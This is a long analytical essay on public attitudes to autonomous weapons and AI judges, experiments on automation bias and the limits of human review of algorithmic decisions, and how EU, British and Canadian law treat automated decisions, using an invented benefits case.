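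Assumptions about accuracy explain part of the 7%. A separate group of 300 Americans, who read the same story without risk figures, estimated the risk of misidentification at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. But those who thought the two drones equally risky still tended to prefer the piloted one.

The researchers also tested whether people mainly want someone to be answerable. One group read that both drones were equally risky and that officers would be held to account for any unlawful killing of civilians. This did not significantly raise support for the autonomous drone. In another survey, 57% said legal accountability would be harder to assign for deaths caused by the autonomous drone, but this belief did not predict which drone respondents preferred.

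These results count against answerability as the main explanation, though not decisively. The two groups totaled only 391 people, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed, and participants may have doubted that anyone would really punish the officers. When Ipsos asked opponents of these weapons for their reasons in 2020, 53% said the weapons would be unaccountable and 66% said they would cross a moral line. People may sincerely give a moral reason for opposing the weapons and still change their minds when they learn that the human kills more civilians.

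*Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, extended the research to Brazil, Germany and China as well as the United States. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about risk had a similar effect in all four countries. Overall support was higher in China. The type of enemy, whether a terrorist group or an aggressive state, made no significant difference.

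Americans were more willing to develop autonomous weapons if other countries did so first. In a Gallup survey covered by Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), 48% of Americans opposed developing these weapons and 39% supported it. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that when respondents were asked to suppose that other countries had developed them first, 53% were in favour and 32% against. Both questions were about development, and people may want their country to have such a weapon without wanting it to fire unsupervised.

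### How much better would AI have to be?

Chan and Kurtis (2026), in *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, designed an experiment to measure how much improvement each person would require. They registered the plan in May 2026, intending to recruit about 1,500 Americans and finish collecting data that month. The registration includes no results.

The design has four groups of 375. Two consider autonomous weapons and two consider AI judges. Within each pair, one group considers AI that acts alone, and the other considers AI with a human who authorises or can override each decision. Everyone compares the AI system with the present human one:

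1. Participants first choose between the two systems without any stated difference in results.
2. The AI system then improves on one measure by 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%. Anyone who still refuses sees improvements of up to 100%. The smallest improvement a person accepts is that person's switching point.
3. Participants repeat this for three measures. For weapons, these are military success, protection of civilians and cost. For judges, they are public safety, equal treatment across groups and cost.
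4. They then say how much worse one measure could become in return for an improvement in another.

People who refuse every improvement on every measure are "never-switchers". Their number would help separate a high price from an absolute objection, which ordinary polls cannot do:

- **Low switching points for AI acting alone** would suggest that most people object mainly to its performance.
- **Many never-switchers for AI acting alone and few with human oversight** would be strong evidence for the middle position. For these people, better results could not replace the human.
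- **Many never-switchers in both cases** would mean that people object to AI having any part in the decision, and that human approval would not satisfy them.
- **More never-switchers for weapons than for judges** would suggest a special objection to machines that kill. Similar numbers would point to a wider objection to machines judging people.
- **Refusal on cost alone** would mean that people accept AI to save lives or treat defendants equally, but not to save money.

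With 375 people per group, differences of less than about six or seven percentage points could be due to chance. The oversight condition also combines a human who must authorise each decision with one who can only override it, so the results cannot show which kind of oversight people want.

Participants can also give up money to support their views. Chan and Kurtis set aside $100 for a group that opposes AI in the field concerned, such as Stop Killer Robots, and participants can cancel, reduce, keep or increase the donation. Keeping it at $100 earns the largest bonus, 75 cents, while cancelling or doubling it earns nothing. The donation is real, but only one randomly selected participant's choice will count, so participants sacrifice very little by accepting a one-in-1,500 chance of losing up to 75 cents.

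### Cadets with a robot adviser

AI may influence a decision even when a human makes the final choice. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied 62 US military cadets who spent three months working with an adviser in a simulated command centre. The adviser was a robot with a humanlike face for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. The cadets then faced an imaginary war and had to choose, on a five-option scale, how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice.

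After giving a first answer, each cadet received written advice to minimise total deaths, which in this scenario meant sacrificing civilians. Twenty of the 41 cadets with a robot adviser (49%) and ten of the 21 with a human adviser (48%) changed their answer. The cadets then received the opposite advice, to put civilians first. Of the 30 who had changed their answer, 28 changed it again, including 16 who returned to their first answer.

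The near-identical percentages don't prove that robots and humans are equally persuasive, because with groups this small the true difference could be about 25 points either way. The study also had no group without advice, so some cadets might have changed their answers anyway. The cadets were 19 on average and 70% male, and they weren't a sample of the general public, so the study doesn't show what the public would accept. It is more informative about the people who might one day supervise such systems. Half of the cadets revised a judgment about mass killing after a short written recommendation, even though they were not in combat.

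### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main American policy on these weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The military must test the weapons under realistic conditions, and those who authorise their use must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Some systems are exempt from this review, including supervised defences against sudden attacks on bases and ships.

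The directive does not require a human decision for each strike. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further operator intervention, then sets out how officials may approve one. It also does not specify what level of judgment is "appropriate". A commander might exercise that judgment by deciding where and when to launch the weapon and what kinds of target it may attack.

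The public seems to want more than the directive requires. In the drone experiment, only 7% of participants chose the autonomous drone when they knew nothing about its accuracy, even though a human commander ordered the strike with either drone. In the poll for Americans for Responsible Innovation, 73% want military policy to require an operator's approval before an AI-powered system can kill a target, which the directive does not require. The directive is also department policy, so the department can revise it without a vote in Congress.

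### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Early in 2026 the AI company Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to end the company's $200 million contract. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), the Pentagon rejected the conditions on 27 February and soon afterwards designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

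A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The ruling concerns the government's power over a supplier and does not settle whether a human must approve each strike.

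YouGov's *Many Americans think AI companies should be able to limit how US military uses tools* (2026) reports a March poll in which 44% of Americans said AI companies should be able to restrict military use of their tools and 25% said the military should be able to use them as it wants. Democrats backed the companies by 64% to 10%, while Republicans backed the military by 47% to 24%. Since both parties want a human to make the final decision, many Republicans apparently object to a company imposing the limit rather than to the limit itself.

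These opinions may not be firm. In Morning Consult's February poll, 56% had heard little or nothing about the dispute. When Americans for Responsible Innovation asked what the government should do if a company refuses to allow such uses, 41% said it should negotiate limits or safeguards, 12% would compel the company, 16% would ban it from doing business in the country, and 31% were not sure.

### Approval under time pressure

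Americans for Responsible Innovation asked about both "meaningful human judgment" and an operator's approval. Support was 75% for the first and 73% for the second, so most respondents probably saw little difference between them. In combat the difference can be large. Jungherr and colleagues explain that control is meaningful only if the person understands what the system is doing, can follow it as it acts, can step in, and can be held responsible. They add that time pressure and complex operations can reduce oversight to a formality.

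People who preferred the piloted drone often said that a human could better tell civilians from fighters. They were evidently picturing someone who looks at the target and can decide not to fire. An invented example shows how approval could fall short of that:

An officer must approve or reject 300 proposed targets in a ten-hour shift, which leaves two minutes for each.

An officer watching live footage might notice a child within two minutes. If he sees only coordinates and a confidence score, he has no independent way to spot a mistake, however long he takes. These systems appeal largely because they are fast. Jungherr and colleagues cite reports that AI-enabled target selection let the United States hit an unprecedented number of targets in a short time during its 2026 strikes on Iran. An officer who stopped to investigate every target would give up much of that advantage, and would probably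 be pressured to move faster.

Approval of this kind would meet the literal terms of the rule that 73% support, but it would be nominal, without the judgment respondents seem to have in mind. The officer could also be blamed for a choice the software had effectively made. Against an incoming missile, there may not be time even for nominal approval. A person can then exercise judgment only beforehand, by deciding whether to switch the system on and what it may shoot at. None of the three American polls specified how long the operator would have or what he would see, so they cannot show how many people would accept a two-minute approval.

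## Whether human review works

An officer with two minutes per target may be unable to judge any of them, but even reviewers with plenty of time can miss the machine's mistakes or change correct answers. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested whether the chance to intervene makes people more willing to use an algorithm and whether it makes the results more accurate.

### More willing and less accurate

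In the autumn of 2021, Sele and Chugunova asked 292 people in Switzerland, about half of them students at the technical university ETH Zurich, to predict how American high school students had ranked on a national maths test. Each participant made 20 predictions from short profiles of nine facts, such as the family's socio-economic status and the student's favourite subject. Before every fifth profile, participants chose whether to receive recommendations from a statistical model or from another person. They knew that both were wrong by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. The two sources' recommendations were almost identical.

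One group of 108 people had to submit the recommendations unchanged. The other 184 could change them as much as they liked. Everyone had a reason to be accurate, because one randomly chosen prediction earned 15 Swiss francs if it came within five percentiles of the student's real rank. The bonus fell by three francs for every further five percentiles of error.

People who could not change the recommendations chose the algorithm 66% of the time, and being able to change them raised this by seven percentage points. The alternative was an equally accurate stranger, and nobody could refuse help altogether, so the experiment can't show how many people would accept an algorithm in place of their own judgment.

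Participants with the option changed 63% of the recommendations, and their final predictions were slightly worse:

Average error without changes: 17.4 percentiles

Average error with changes: 18.0 percentiles

Increase: 0.6 percentiles, or about 3%

The human monitors were nevertheless more confident in their predictions than the other group (48 out of 100, compared with 41). They intervened slightly less often when a recommendation was badly wrong (60%) than when it was closer to the truth (64%), and when they did intervene on a badly wrong one, they made smaller changes. Sele and Chugunova conclude that the monitors failed as an "emergency brake".

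However, the experiment made it hard for participants to catch the model's errors. They saw the same nine facts as the model, and nothing on the screen showed when a student had done far better than those facts would suggest. A parole board that interviews a prisoner can learn things the score leaves out. The experiment applies better to reviewers who have only the same information as the machine, such as an officer looking at coordinates and a confidence score.

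Participants still wanted human monitors. They were asked how often a human should stay involved when algorithms make important decisions, and their average answer was 75 on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always). They may not have realised that their changes had reduced accuracy, or they may have thought the loss worth accepting.

### When review improves accuracy

A reviewer can correct wrong outputs and spoil right ones. Review reduces the number of errors only if:

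e × c > (1 − e) × o

Here e is the system's error rate, c is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and o is the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrules. The table uses invented figures to show what happens to 1,000 cases when a reviewer corrects 40% of errors and wrongly overrules 5% of correct outputs.

| System's error rate | Errors before review | Corrected | Spoiled | Errors after review |
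|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 300 | 120 | 35 | 215 |
| 10% | 100 | 40 | 45 | 105 |
| 2% | 20 | 8 | 49 | 61 |

The same reviewer reduces a poor system's errors by more than a quarter but triples those of a very good one. This reviewer lowers the total number of errors only if the system gets more than one case in nine wrong. With a 2% error rate, a reviewer who still corrected 40% of the errors would have to wrongly change fewer than about one in 120 correct outputs to lower the total.

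In practice, c and o would probably change as the system improved. Lyell and Coiera reviewed the research and found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. Reviewers who grow used to good outputs may therefore catch fewer of the remaining mistakes. They may also spoil fewer correct outputs, which would limit the damage. A reviewer who approved everything would add cost and delay without affecting accuracy.

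Reviewers could look only at doubtful cases. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers. Suppose the system with a 2% error rate flags 100 of its 1,000 cases, and these contain 15 of its 20 errors. The reviewer in the table would correct six and spoil about four, leaving 18 errors instead of 61. But this works only if the system is good at flagging the cases it may have got wrong, and the five errors it didn't flag would go through unreviewed.

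Human review looks better in studies that compare people who use AI with people working alone. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant for checking the paperwork in cases that a plaintiff can win because the defendant never responded. Reviewers who used it were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than those who did not, and it shortened the work by roughly a quarter to a third. That is a good reason to give reviewers the tool, but it doesn't show whether they made the tool's answers more accurate. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judging, describes a laboratory study by Green and Chen in which people who received an algorithm's advice predicted better than people without it, but significantly worse than the algorithm.

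Results from real courts are mixed. *Man and machine* describes an experiment in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time, but their error rates did not differ significantly from a control group's. A meta-analysis of 22 observational studies linked risk assessments to small reductions in both imprisonment and reoffending. Another study found that some judges did better than the algorithm's recommendations. Some reviewers may therefore need to overrule the system more often and others hardly at all, a difference that an average for all reviewers would not show.

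### Deferring too much, too little or unequally

Researchers first studied automation bias in older systems, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds evidence of it in decisions made with AI, including medical diagnosis. In one randomised experiment, 2,784 people labelled data using suggestions they believed came from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, and people with a favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. Labelling data is very different from sentencing, but an official with many cases to review also saves effort by approving what the AI suggests.

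Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) measured both mistakes by asking 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, to identify a target. The cadets answered, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. The cadets showed less automation bias than 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries, and were better at judging when to trust the algorithm.

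Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training may explain the difference, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets also volunteered for the survey, so they may have been more interested in the subject than other cadets. Both groups committed to an answer before seeing any advice, which probably made them less likely to follow it. The results may therefore understate how much officers would defer to a machine if they saw its answer first.

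Kahn and colleagues also give an example of harm caused by rejecting correct advice. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. The ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

People may also follow a machine more readily when it confirms a prejudice. In another experiment by Green and Chen, participants deferred more to an algorithm when it rated a black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk. Research on predictions of teachers' performance has found a similar pattern, called selective adherence. Participants showed no general automation bias, but they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. It made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm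 or a human expert.

Reviewers can therefore correct errors for one group while leaving or adding them for another. A bias audit that checks only the software's outputs, as New York City's does for hiring tools, would miss this, so an auditor would also have to compare the final decisions.

### How a weak safeguard can help a bad system

The legal scholar Ben Green argues that ineffective review can be worse than useless. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021), he examined 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents on human oversight. He found three approaches and objects to each:

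- Some policies restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine. An agency can escape the restriction by adding a person who approves everything.
- Others leave the final decision to an official's discretion. But officials often use it badly, as when American judges override recommendations for release and hold more defendants in jail.
- The strictest require "meaningful" oversight, in which the reviewer understands the system, can overrule it and considers all the relevant information. But explanations can make people trust a wrong recommendation more, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it.

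The objection to explanations applies to those given to reviewers. An explanation could still help a rejected applicant see what to challenge, even if the same text made the reviewer too trusting.

Green argues that the promise of human review may lead a government to approve an algorithm it would not trust to decide alone. If the human can't check the results reliably, the original reason for distrust remains, but the public sees less reason to worry and critics have a harder case to make.

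Green finds this reasoning in the Wisconsin ruling that risk scores may inform sentences but not determine them. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because he would have received the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is useless unless it changes some sentences, since it can't improve sentencing otherwise. If the court doubted the score's accuracy, he argues, it should have demanded a better tool instead of relying on judges to notice the score's mistakes.

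Green argues convincingly against officials who present human review as a cure for a bad system, but the argument is weaker against taking advice from imperfect systems, since an algorithm too unreliable to replace a person may still help one. Reviewers also do not always fail. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), which Green cites, studied a tool for screening reports of child abuse and neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and found that staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

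He would instead make agencies justify a system before they use it. An agency would have to show in writing that the decision is suitable for an algorithm, that the algorithm is reliable, and that evidence supports the proposed form of human review. The public would then have to approve the plan. In effect, the agency would have to estimate c and o in advance instead of assuming that its reviewers will do more good than harm.

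### Who takes the blame

Many people want a human to decide because they want someone to be answerable. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish warns that this can put the blame on a person who had little control. She compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. The human operator of an automated system can similarly end up protecting the reputation of the technology and its designers.

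Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps that were sending water to the reactor. But the control room had no instrument that directly showed the cooling water level, and the reading they relied on was misleading. Managers had also ignored recurring problems with a filter. Early news coverage blamed human error. The operators did make mistakes, but they might not have made them with better instruments.

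Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police arrested a man because of an obviously incorrect facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the companies behind the technology blamed its users. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and people well above the detective's level had decided to use it. Disciplining the detective could make the next detective more careful, but it would not improve the system.

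Accountability can still help. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research in which people who had to answer for their decisions showed less automation bias. This is a reason to hold reviewers responsible for what they can control, such as whether they read the file, and to hold managers responsible for the caseload and the choice of system.

People who will be held responsible for a decision may also be tempted to avoid that responsibility by handing the decision to a machine. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, gave people a choice between funding a mosquito net for one child and funding vitamin A supplements for seven. Participants could decide themselves or hand the choice over, either to an AI or to another participant, depending on their group. The researchers actually paid one donation in ten.

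In a first study of 800 people, mostly students at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, 17% of those who could delegate to an AI did so, compared with 7% of those who could delegate to a person. A second study, with much larger samples from Germany and the United States, found 28% and 18%. It also compared real donations with hypothetical ones:

| Delegate | Chose to delegate, hypothetical donation | Chose to delegate, real donation |
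|---|---|---|
| AI | 25.9% | 29.7% |
| Another person | 20.7% | 15.9% |

When the choice had real consequences, people were more willing to leave it to an AI and less willing to leave it to a person. Those who delegated said they felt less responsible than those who decided themselves, and the difference was larger when the delegate was an AI. People who could delegate to an AI also rated its abilities higher when the donation was real (2.81 versus 2.63 out of 5). Hüholt and Szech suspect that some convinced themselves to trust the AI so that they could hand over responsibility with a clear conscience.

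Participants' own explanations only partly support this. In the first study, 19% of those who delegated to an AI mentioned handing over responsibility, while 44% said it would make a better decision. Among those who delegated to a person, 44% mentioned responsibility. People may not admit to wanting to avoid responsibility, or even recognise it, but some may simply have thought the AI would choose better. Most participants made the decision themselves, but more than a quarter of those offered an AI gave it the choice without knowing how it worked. A reviewer with the same inclination could keep the formal power to decide but leave the decision to the machine.

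### Designs for better review

One remedy is to make reviewers reach their own judgment before they see the machine's. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested this with 150 people in Spain. Participants read witness statements in three criminal cases and judged how likely each defendant was to be guilty. Half gave a judgment before seeing an assessment from a supposed AI system, and half saw the assessment first. In the third case, the AI's assessment contradicted the witnesses.

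In that case, 66% of those who had not yet seen the AI's assessment judged correctly, compared with 37% of those who had. But the advantage largely disappeared once the first group saw the wrong assessment and had to confirm or change their own answer. After that, 43% of them answered correctly, compared with 34% of the group that had seen the AI's assessment first, a difference that could be due to chance. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, gave almost the same result. When the AI was wrong, 31% of those who judged first and 30% of the others got all three final answers right.

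In the first experiment, only 17% of participants accepted the AI's wrong assessment, so many others must have chosen "medium" probability of guilt, which counted as incorrect. Agudo and colleagues suggest using AI as a second opinion after the human has judged, and referring disagreements to another person or a committee. Their results support recording the first judgment, because otherwise nobody would know that the reviewer had been right before seeing the AI's answer. They did not test whether a committee would choose correctly.

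Other experiments have found more benefit in having people judge first, before they see any advice. In one cited by Agudo and colleagues, people judging the risk that defendants would miss court or be arrested again were most accurate when they made their own prediction first. In another, people identifying the main source of carbohydrate in a meal were less likely to follow wrong advice if they answered first. Judging first therefore seems worth requiring, but it does not reliably protect the final decision from wrong advice.

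*More time and smaller caseloads* would help reviewers who have the relevant information but no time to read it. It is less certain that time pressure itself causes automation bias. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites studies suggesting that it may, while *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists working with AI, describes the evidence as mixed and suggests that the effect depends on the task. A minimum review time would also be expensive. If doctors at Cigna had spent ten minutes on each of the 300,000 claims they refused over two months, the work would have taken 50,000 hours, enough to occupy about 180 doctors working seven hours a day. An insurer would lose much of what it saved through automation, so it would be tempted to ignore a rule that wasn't enforced.

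*Freedom to overrule without penalty* depends on more than the formal power to do so. Prison officials in Catalonia use a risk assessment called RisCanvi. Agudo and colleagues report that officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, even though fewer than one in five prisoners it rates as high risk reoffend. An official who changes the rating needs another person's approval, so disagreeing takes more work than agreeing. Given the effect of extra effort in the data-labelling experiment, this probably discourages some corrections.

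A second opinion can also prevent bad overrides. Allegheny County required written reasons and a supervisor's approval for overrides, and its staff still corrected many errors. It might be fairer to ask reviewers for reasons whether they agree or disagree with the system, so that approving its output is no longer the easy choice. An agency could also make it harder to overrule the system against the person affected than in their favour, as New York's parole rules do.

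*Seeded test cases* are cases with known answers that managers mix into the reviewer's ordinary work. They directly measure how often the reviewer corrects errors (c) and how often the reviewer spoils correct outputs (o). If a reviewer corrects 40 of 100 planted errors, the true rate is probably between 30% and 50%. Measuring o takes many more cases when the system is accurate, because spoiling even 1% of correct outputs could make the review do more harm than good. The method also needs answers that nobody could reasonably dispute. A manager can plant a file that confuses two people with the same name, but not a parole case that depends on how much mercy to show, because reasonable people disagree about that.

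*Published overturn rates* would reveal an office that approves everything, but they are easy to misread. The reviewer who corrects 40 errors and spoils 45 correct outputs overrules the system in 85 cases out of 1,000 and leaves 105 errors. A reviewer who corrects 85 errors and spoils nothing has the same overturn rate but leaves only 15 errors. A low rate could mean that the system is accurate or that nobody is checking it. Agencies would need to publish the rate together with results from test cases or later outcomes, broken down by group.

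Reviewers also need to maintain the skills that good judgment requires. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* cites airlines, which train pilots in how automation can fail and encourage them to fly by hand occasionally. Parole boards and hospitals could similarly decide some cases without AI. This would preserve skill and provide a comparison group to show whether people do better with or without AI.

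### Reasons beyond accuracy

People may want a human to decide even if that leads to more errors. Job applicants, for instance, valued an appeal about equally at every error rate tested. Another reason for human decisions, according to a paper on human supervision by the French data protection authority (CNIL, 2024), is that fields such as justice require people to consider ethics, social context and long-term consequences as well as probabilities.

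This reply shows a limit of the formula, which assumes that every case has a right answer. Suppose a risk score correctly estimates that a prisoner has a 30% chance of reoffending, and the board releases him because he is dying. The board has not replaced a right answer with a wrong one, because the score did not measure whether he should die in prison. The formula applies to the prediction and to whether the facts in the file are true, but there may be no error rate to calculate for judgments about what the prisoner deserves.

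The wish for human involvement can therefore justify giving a person real authority over the moral part of a decision, even if decisions become somewhat less consistent. It can also justify a hearing that rarely changes the outcome, if the people affected value being heard and know how rarely it does. It is a weaker reason to let officials alter predictions when their changes make the predictions less accurate. In the example with a 2% error rate, review adds 41 wrong decisions for every 1,000 cases. Some of the people who receive those decisions might have preferred the machine, and making human review opt-in would at least let them choose.

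These reasons also don't justify nominal review. People who want to be heard, or who want a responsible decision-maker, get neither when an official signs off without reading the file.

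## European, British and Canadian rules on automated decisions

European and British law give people extra rights when a machine alone makes a serious decision about them. If the law counts a signature as a human decision, people can lose those rights when an official signs a refusal without reading the file. Canada's federal rules depend mainly on how serious the decision is.

In an invented case, Maria leaves her job to care for her sick mother and applies for unemployment benefit, which her country denies to people who leave work without good reason. The benefits agency's AI system processes her application and a form on which her former employer gave the reason for leaving only as "resigned". The system classifies her as having left without good reason, and the agency refuses the benefit. A person reading the file might have asked her why she resigned. Somebody also has to judge whether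 a parent's illness is a good enough reason, which is partly a moral question.

### The European right and its exceptions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whether an organisation processes personal data with AI or with a simple formula. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way, as refusing them a benefit does. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, treats the article as a prohibition in principle, so Maria would not have had to object in advance.

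The text of the article, reproduced in the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), allows three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises the automated decision.
- The person has given explicit consent.

A benefits agency would normally rely on a law to automate decisions, which gives Maria a weaker guarantee than a bank customer has. Article 22 entitles people to human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision when an organisation relies on a contract or consent. If a law authorises the automation, Article 22 requires only that the law include "suitable measures" to protect people's rights. The GDPR's preamble recommends human intervention, an explanation and a chance to challenge the decision in every case, but a preamble guides interpretation and does not create rights by itself. Maria's safeguards would therefore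 depend on her own country's law.

She could also ask how the system works. The agency must tell her that it makes decisions automatically and give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". If the decision relied on health data, the agency would need her explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

### When a score counts as a decision

The agency may reply that an official approved the refusal, so the decision was not fully automated. SCHUFA, a German company that rates people's creditworthiness, used a similar defence against a woman the court calls OQ. A lender had refused her a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase some entries she said were wrong.

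SCHUFA told OQ her score and described in broad terms how it calculates scores. It refused to disclose which facts it had used or how it weighted them, citing trade secrecy. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

The administrative court in Wiesbaden saw that this argument could leave OQ without an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would not have to explain the lender's decision and the lender could not explain how SCHUFA had calculated the score. In December 2023 the CJEU closed this gap. According to its press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), a score is itself an automated decision if clients such as banks give it "a determining role" in granting credit.

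The ruling would help Maria most if one public body had scored her and another had refused the benefit based on that score. If the official and the system belong to the same agency, she could argue that the same reasoning applies, but the CJEU did not decide such a case. She would also need evidence of how much the official relied on the system.

The case also shows that such rights can work too slowly for someone who has lost her wages and needs an answer within weeks. OQ complained to the data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse in October 2018, and the commissioner rejected the complaint in June 2020. The CJEU ruled more than five years after the complaint, and it left the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law contained a valid exception.

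### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also covers systems that only advise. The European Commission's *Essential Services* classifies a system as high-risk if it recommends to a case handler whether to grant unemployment benefit. A system that only flags applications for a fraud check is also high-risk, because the flag can delay a payment or lead to a refusal. A tool that summarises medical reports is exempt if the case handler must review the relevant information before deciding. Software that only applies rules written by people, such as an income limit, generally falls outside the Act, but the GDPR still applies to it.

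The Commission's examples include systems that insurers use to assess applicants and set prices, but exclude systems that handle health insurance claims. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act restricts those claims systems.

Three articles of the Act would matter to Maria. The Commission's website gives their current text:

- **Oversight.** *Article 14* requires the system's developer to design it so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output and override it. It must also help them stay aware of automation bias.
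- **Duties of users.** *Article 26* requires the agency to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The agency must tell Maria that it is using the system, even if the system only assists an official, and must normally keep the system's logs for at least six months.
- **Explanation.** *Article 86* entitles her to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

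Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of any significant decision based on a high-risk system's output, even if an official signed off on it. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide one. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, points out that the GDPR's right to an explanation therefore takes priority when the decision was fully automated.

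The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that an explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. If the agency tells Maria that the employer's form gave no reason for her resignation, she can send a letter from her mother's doctor, but if it tells her only that the system considered her employment history, she doesn't know what to correct. Article 86 doesn't oblige the agency to reconsider once she has spotted the mistake, so she would need to appeal under other law.

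None of the three articles requires a human to decide every benefit claim. The overseer must be able to reverse the system's output but need not examine each file, and Article 26 sets no maximum caseload. Experiments in which reviewers deferred to wrong advice suggest that being aware of automation bias will not be enough to prevent it. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face on camera. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities.

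### Dates after the 2026 changes

Most of these duties do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Articles 14 and 26 had been due to apply from 2 August 2026.

| Rule | Current date |
|---|---|
| Articles 14 and 26, for listed uses such as benefits, hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 |
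| Articles 14 and 26, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Compliance deadline for older high-risk systems used by public authorities | 2 August 2030 |
| Article 86 | 2 August 2026 (not postponed) |

The August 2030 deadline matters most to Maria. An agency has until then to comply if it starts using a system before December 2027 and does not significantly change the system's design. Postponing the other duties by 16 months therefore gave agencies 16 more months to introduce systems that qualify for the later deadline.

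Even if Article 86 already applies, an agency could argue that it does not yet give Maria a right to an explanation. The right depends on the system being high-risk, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The transitional rule for older systems also refers to the whole Act, not just to the postponed duties. For now, her safer claims are under the GDPR and her country's benefits law.

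### Britain since February 2026

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes this as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards. The change took effect on 5 February 2026 and does not apply to earlier decisions.

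A British agency can now automate Maria's decision without fitting it into one of the three exceptions, provided it has an ordinary legal basis for using her data. Strict limits remain for sensitive information such as health data. The agency must give her information about the decision, let her make representations, have a person intervene if she asks, and let her contest the result. These safeguards apply whether the agency relies on a law, a contract or consent, so the British text is clearer than the European one on this point. But Maria has no general right to insist from the start that a human decide.

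The safeguards apply to significant decisions made without "meaningful human involvement". *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), the part of the Data Protection Act that covers law enforcement, now contains the same test. Signing whatever the system produces should not count as meaningful involvement, so Maria would keep her safeguards despite the official's signature. The agency must also consider how much the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics, when it judges whether involvement is meaningful.

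Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean* explains the test for employers. A human must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and must have the authority to change it. If an official first looked at Maria's case after the refusal letter went out, the review would be a remedy for an automated decision, not involvement in making it. Whether the test catches nominal review will depend on how closely the regulator examines reviews.

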